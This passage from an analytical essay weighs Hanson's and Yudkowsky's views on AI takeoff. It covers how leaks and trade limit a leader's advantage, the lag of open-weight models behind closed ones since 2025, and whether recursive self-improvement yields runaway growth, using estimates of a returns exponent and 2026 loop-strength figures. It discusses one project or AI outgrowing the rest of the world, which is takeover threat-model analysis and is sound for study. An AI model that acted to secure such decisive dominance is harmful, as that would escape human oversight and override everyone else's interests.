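Fast growth alone does not mean a takeover, because a project would start much smaller than the world economy. A project producing a millionth of world output, a little over $100 million a year, would reach 0.4% of today's total after a year of monthly doublings, or about 4,000-fold growth. Matching the rest of the world would take about 20 doublings, which is 20 months at one a month but only 40 weeks at one every two weeks. So on the fastest version of Hanson's growth forecast, a one-year lead with no leaks would be enough for even this small project to outproduce the rest of the world.

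Hanson's growth forecast makes his forecast about winners harder to defend. A year's lead would matter little if growth stayed near its present rate, but he expects growth to speed up, so he needs leads to shrink as it does.

He had two ways to make this plausible. First, the year's lead in his scenario comes at the start, when the new economy is still speeding up. If output grows by only 50% in that year, the leader is at most 50% ahead when its rivals join in. Second, he had suggested in *Outside View of Singularity* that a first mover's lead might be a fixed fraction of the doubling time. A one-year lead with a 15-year doubling time would then correspond to a two-day lead with a one-month doubling time, which would again be worth about 5%.

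Two days is very little time to notice a discovery, understand it and put it to use. People take much longer than that to change jobs, publish papers and win regulatory approval. Fast emulations could copy one another's work more quickly, so leaks might speed up with everything else, but secrecy laws and the time needed to build equipment would not automatically change.

Partial leakage can also do a great deal. Suppose rivals grow at some fraction of the leader's rate during the year, because they copy its methods or rent its workers. With a one-month doubling time, the results are:

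| Rivals' growth, as a share of the leader's | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|
| None | About 4,000 times |
| 50% | 64 times |
| 90% | 2.3 times |
| 99% | 9% |

So Hanson's argument requires rivals to keep up almost completely, not just to learn something from the leader. Trade might help them keep up, because a leader that buys chips, power and materials from others shares its growth with them. A leader that tries to make everything itself will probably grow more slowly. Yudkowsky replied in "Total Nano Domination" that a molecular factory could make its own parts and solar cells, which would free its owner from most suppliers. Hanson's prediction of moderate inequality therefore depends on how long the leader needs the rest of the economy.

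### Open and closed AI models since 2025

How widely AI companies share their models is now a rough measure of leakage. Some publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

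Other comparisons give a longer lag. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and open models were about seven months behind in understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares public and private tests and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that poor hosting may lower open models' scores on the private tests.

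These averages may miss what matters to users. Since DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months, according to the newsletter Interconnects, which notes that such scores come from simple test setups without the coding tools that models train with. In *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic its money. They thought nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

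A four-month lead puts a group less than 2% ahead in an economy that doubles every 15 years. If the economy doubled every month, the same lead would make the leader 16 times as large as its follower, and a seven-month lead would make it 128 times as large. Today's lag would therefore be far too long for inequality to stay as moderate as Hanson expects, if the lag stayed the same after growth sped up.

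The race between closed developers is tighter. In 2025, models from xAI, Google and OpenAI each spent time at the top of LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. If past wins had strongly helped companies win again, the lead should have changed hands less often. Methods also spread quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training in detail. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which worked in a similar way, with its weights and a description of the training.

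Open-weight models are a serious problem for what Yudkowsky wrote about trade between AIs. They are the kind of ready-made learned content that he could not find for sale in 2008, and developers now routinely build on them. Developers can also train one model on another's answers without translating its internal concepts. Yudkowsky was right that people cannot install these improvements in their own brains, though they can use the models as tools.

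Closed developers still keep their weights and most details of their training private. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Yudkowsky's argument is about a hidden lead, which public comparisons could miss because they cover only models that outsiders can test. A company that reserved its best model for its own research could be further ahead than these figures suggest.

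Evidence from this period cannot settle whether one group would capture the gains, because Hanson's theory of leaks and Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure both predict small leads under current conditions. People still direct AI research, and much of each company's progress comes from outside it. Researchers change employers, read the same papers and use chips from the same few suppliers.

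The two views predict different outcomes once AI systems can do nearly all the research themselves. If Hanson is right, the lag should shrink from months to weeks or days as progress speeds up, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, one developer's lead should grow because its rivals can no longer obtain most of what drives its progress. The slight widening of the open-closed gap since 2025 is too small to favour either view. A stable gap up to full automation would not be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, since he expected the change to come suddenly.

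## Whether self-improvement produces runaway growth

Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead suddenly because he thought a self-improving AI would get better at design faster than good designs became harder to find. If he was wrong, an AI could rewrite every part of itself and still progress no faster than a strong research team. This disagreement is largely about the value of a single exponent, which researchers have recently tried to estimate.

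### What feedback does to a growth curve

Let Q be how much useful research an AI can do per year on fixed hardware, and let E be all the effort that has ever gone into improving it. Suppose that

Q = E^b

The exponent b describes the returns to effort. Doubling the total effort so far raises Q by 41% if b = 0.5, doubles it if b = 1 and quadruples it if b = 2.

If people do the research at a constant rate, E grows by the same amount every year and Q rises as a power of time. If the AI does the research, effort accumulates at the rate Q, so

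dE/dt = E^b

The table starts both cases from E = 1, with one unit of effort in the first year and t in years.

| b | Q with constant effort | Q with feedback | First three doublings, constant effort | First three doublings, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t)^0.5 | 1 + t/2 | 3, 12 and 48 years | 2, 4 and 8 years |
| 1 | 1 + t | e^t | 1, 2 and 4 years | 0.7 years each |
| 2 | (1 + t)^2 | 1 / (1 − t)^2 | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 years | 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15 years |

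With feedback, each doubling takes 2^(1/b − 1) times as long as the one before. If b is below 1, the doublings get longer and Q grows as a power of time. If b is 1, they all take the same time. If b is above 1, they get shorter, and Q reaches infinity after 1/(b − 1) years, which is one year when b = 2. Feedback therefore speeds up progress in every row, but growth runs away only if b is above 1.

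Yudkowsky made a similar point with money in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Suppose a friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If he spends the $500, his income rises once and then stays flat. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the feedback is real and his savings grow exponentially, but they take more than 17 years to double, and nobody would call that a foom.

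In the comments, Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce one another without making growth accelerate. He also thought Yudkowsky's equation left out what even the simplest economic growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving AIs would not take off, and added that if returns were weak enough, progress would be slower with feedback than without it. He conceded too much about the equation above, because at b = 0.5 progress is still faster with feedback than without it, although the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

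His argument that progress would stay at a steady, human pace only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate is also too strong. In the equation, only b = 1 gives perfectly steady growth, but values near 1 keep growth nearly steady for a long time. If b = 0.9, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, so after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the doubling time has only about doubled, and if b = 1.1, it has only about halved.

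A reader also pointed out that steady exponential growth can be fast or slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff if he could not make numerical predictions. Yudkowsky answered that he was predicting only that an AI's speed would fall outside the narrow range familiar to people. But AI development starts within that range, because human researchers set the initial pace. How soon it leaves the range depends on b and on how much faster the AI works once it takes over the research.

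Extra hardware could also make a large difference. In December 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that acquires 10,000 times as much computing power and perhaps improves itself only ten times faster as a result. If b = 0.5, the doubling time returns to its earlier value after about three doublings of Q. If b = 0.9, that takes about thirty doublings, and by then Q has grown a billionfold. A system with returns slightly below the threshold could therefore still foom in any sense that matters to people, although its curve never reaches infinity.

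Yudkowsky compared adding hardware to adding uranium to a nuclear pile, which can make a dying reaction self-sustaining. In the equation, hardware changes the speed but not b, so adding more cannot have this effect. His comparison would fit better than the equation if a larger AI could find kinds of improvement that a smaller one would never find.

### Returns in the evolution of human brains

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes, using the multiplication factor k from Fermi's reactor. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. Even millions of copies of a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's would achieve little more than one copy, and it would be cheaper to hire people. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above one,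 an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, and it far outpaces everyone else.

Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns came mainly from human evolution. About 3.2 million years separate the fossils he used for *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the last, the later step should have taken much longer than the earlier one. Yudkowsky admitted that the steps between named fossils are not equal gains in intelligence. He relied on brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which he took as signs of steady or slightly accelerating improvement.

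An obvious objection is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger. The more our ancestors did with their brains, the more their survival would have depended on them, so equal periods of time need not mean equal effort. Yudkowsky answered with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does spread, this takes about

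2 ln(N) / s generations

where N is the size of the population. For half a million individuals, a mutation worth 3% has a 6% chance and takes about 875 generations. A mutation worth 0.1% has a 0.2% chance and takes about 26,000 generations, or more than 600,000 years at 25 years each. If improvements to the brain had quickly become almost worthless, then, evolution should have nearly stopped making them.

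This answer holds for reproductive fitness, which is not the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if everyone competes to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny mental advantage can lead to many more children. An AI trying to improve its own code gets no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better.

He also argued from humans' lack of competitors in intelligence. If the returns on improving intelligence fell steeply, chimpanzees should have had time to catch up while our ancestors struggled with the harder steps. He contrasted this with poison, which millions of species have, though none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest.

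To apply this to AI, Yudkowsky assumed that each step would be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection. Engineers can imagine a whole wheel before they build one, whereas evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is rarely useful. If engineers took eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to match *Homo sapiens*. He acknowledged that this argument has a gap, since the early steps might be very easy for engineers and the later ones only a little easier than they were for evolution.

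Even if we accept the evidence, it doesn't clearly show that b is greater than 1. Steady improvement under steady selection corresponds to b = 1, which gives exponential growth with feedback but never reaches infinity in finite time. The value of b also depends on how we measure Q. If a brain twice as large can do ten times as much science, steady growth in brain size produces much faster growth in scientific output. Yudkowsky thought something like this was true, arguing that no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human researcher.

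Other cases Yudkowsky listed point in both directions. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. But better programming allowed Deep Rybka 3 to reach a rating of about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power Deep Blue had used to reach about 2,700. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of returns covers all these cases.

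The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to the evolutionary argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and for most of their evolution an ability to do science would not have helped them do that. Large gains in general usefulness could therefore fail to appear for millions of years and then appear almost at once. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so Christiano expected them to make such gains gradually.

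This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about returns. If brains improved steadily while selection favoured something else, engineers who aim directly at usefulness might do better. But they can select only for what they know how to measure, so they might miss an important ability until late, as evolution did.

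Henrich argues that humans pulled ahead by accumulating culture. If culture explains most of the gap between people and chimpanzees, the gap is weak evidence about the returns to redesigning a brain. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this in 2008, when he suggested that a small difference between brains might decide whether a species can accumulate ideas at all. But a species gains that ability only once, so an AI that has already learned from human writing may gain much less from its next redesign.

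### Do the easy gains run out?

Hanson doubted runaway growth for reasons that did not depend on the details of evolution. He thought that access to its own code would not be enough for an AI to know what to change, and that strong improvement loops usually ran out quickly. Yudkowsky asked why the easy gains should run out at about the human level and not far above it. The question is fair, since nothing suggests that human brains are near a natural limit. One possible answer is that AI systems learn largely from what people have written and done, which may be easier to match than to surpass.

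*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which easy gains could produce only a burst of progress. First, suppose that training an AI has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one. Making that stage a thousand times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by slightly less than half. After that, nearly all the computing power goes to the stage they cannot improve. Second, some improvements have a low limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, a perfect version can only double its speed. In both examples, b is high at first and then falls.

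Improvements have become harder to find in many industries. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. But chips went through about twenty doublings over that period, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded nearly five doublings of transistors, well above the threshold of one needed to avoid a fizzle. If chip designers had improved as fast as their chips, they would have easily kept ahead of the growing difficulty.

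In the American economy as a whole, however, the return was well below one. Bloom and his colleagues estimated that research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. A return of one would have required productivity to rise more than twentyfold too, and it rose far less.

So it matters a lot which of these fields AI research resembles. Chip design has high returns, but its results also depend on factories that take years to build. An AI developer can install new software within hours, so if software research also has high returns, self-improvement could proceed much faster.

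### Estimates for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether better software alone could produce runaway growth if AI systems could do every task in AI research and the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed. It measures returns by the exponent b, the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

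An example in the report shows how close a fizzle and an explosion can be. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Time each doubling takes | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | 0.63 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | 1.7 |

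Research gets harder in both rows. In the explosion row, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and all the doublings together take eight months. This explosion requires only more copies of the same researcher. Yudkowsky had ranked extra copies below faster and larger minds, and better-designed minds highest, so by his ranking this is a conservative route to an explosion.

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated laboratory, so Forethought estimated b from human research. Epoch AI had measured how quickly the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition fell, and compared this with growth in the number of researchers. Its median estimate of b was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, the estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reducing the data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs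 that solve certain logic problems. A preliminary analysis suggested that b for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

Most of these estimates are above one, though the range for image recognition includes values below one, which imply a fizzle. Progress could still be fast at first in a fizzle. If software first doubled in a month and b were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would improve software roughly thirtyfold in under a year, and progress would then be much slower.

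The most disputed assumption concerns experiments. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and the computing power available to them has grown along with their numbers. If some of the past progress came from running more experiments, 1.4 is too high an estimate of the return to researchers' thinking alone. Suppose, for illustration, that thinking accounts for a share a of research effort, that experiments account for the rest, and that both have grown at the same rate. If only the thinking grows from now on, the effective return is a × 1.4, which exceeds one only if a is above 71%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a is close to that share, the return falls to about 0.5.

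Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. If that compute falls as fast as the software improves, the full 1.4 applies again. The same argument could apply to training runs, which now take months for each new generation of models but could get shorter as training becomes more efficient.

Small experiments may not be able to replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that the methods behind recent progress have helped large models much more than small ones, with gains of about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. If the best new methods help only on bigger machines, developers with fixed hardware could discover many of them and benefit little. But developers may have found these methods because they expected to build large models, and with fixed hardware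 they would have a reason to look for others.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to judge whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In simplified form, their condition is

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from software > 1

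They set the return to research at one, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With these figures, each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped programmers. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. By one estimate, the actual gain was therefore about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of the software makes research only about 48% more productive. The next doubling needs twice as much research, so the gain is too small to sustain runaway growth.

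The fourfold figure is a company's report of its own employees' impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it was very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The estimate of software progress is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table applies their condition to these figures, with research effort still tripling each year. A value above one means progress sustains itself.

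| Reported productivity gain | Loop strength if software efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The loop's strength exceeds one only when the two most generous figures are combined. This suggests that progress was probably not yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion depends heavily on numbers that companies have not published. Even if the loop's strength stayed at 0.6, feedback would eventually make software progress more than twice as fast as growth in human researchers and hardware alone would.

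Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came from the last four points, each of those points was worth about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues thought the gain per point was probably rising and did not rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future.

They also suggest estimating the gain from what developers spend. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute. Combined with older estimates of the extent to which better models can replace additional copies, the 15% threshold implies that a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget, and perhaps all of it, on running AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold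 in six months. Without the starting share, we can't tell how close this brings the company to half.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models it released in 2025. These are again the company's own figures. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure of research, because an AI can write a lot of code without finding anything new. In company tests, models also beat people on many optimization problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complex debugging.

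Forecasts made before most of this evidence were cautious. In an August 2025 study by METR, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 8%. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark put the chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%, but his forecast was about automation, and even full automation is compatible with a feedback loop below one.

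### Which results would favour each account

Runaway software progress inside one company, on fixed hardware, would support Yudkowsky's view. The company would need little from anyone else, and its lead would grow for the reason Yudkowsky gave when explaining Engelbart's failure. The evidence would be especially strong if b stayed above one through a thousandfold improvement, because the easiest gains should be gone by then.

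Progress could also accelerate through the wider economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain itself even if software research alone could not, although they expect it to be slower. It fits Hanson's account much better than a software-only loop does, since chip makers, power companies and customers would all take part and the growth would show up in world product. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view similarly, with many people's inventions giving others a starting point, as gears did for steam engines and steam engines did for railways.

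Hanson can also use an economic loop to answer the objection that steady growth would be a coincidence. If a factory and its machine workers can build a second factory with its own workers, two factories can build two more in the same time. Output then doubles in the time it takes to build a copy, without any fine tuning. This is the case b = 1, and it follows from copying, whatever the returns to better designs. Software feedback just below the threshold is a much less convincing basis for Hanson's forecast. To speed up growth 60 to 250 times, the strength of the loop would have to settle between about 0.983 and 0.996, which is the kind of coincidence Yudkowsky objected to.

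A third possibility is that AI becomes extremely good at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, where it can check its own answers, while progress elsewhere stays slow. World product might then hardly change during the acceleration. This would resemble Yudkowsky's expectation of ordinary economic growth until very late, but only if the narrow skills eventually produced broader ones. If progress stalled at a stage of research that AI could not improve, the acceleration would end as Hanson expected.

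Developers could learn which loop they are in well before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, much more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, one company could run most of the loop on the hardware it already has. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, faster progress will require more chips.
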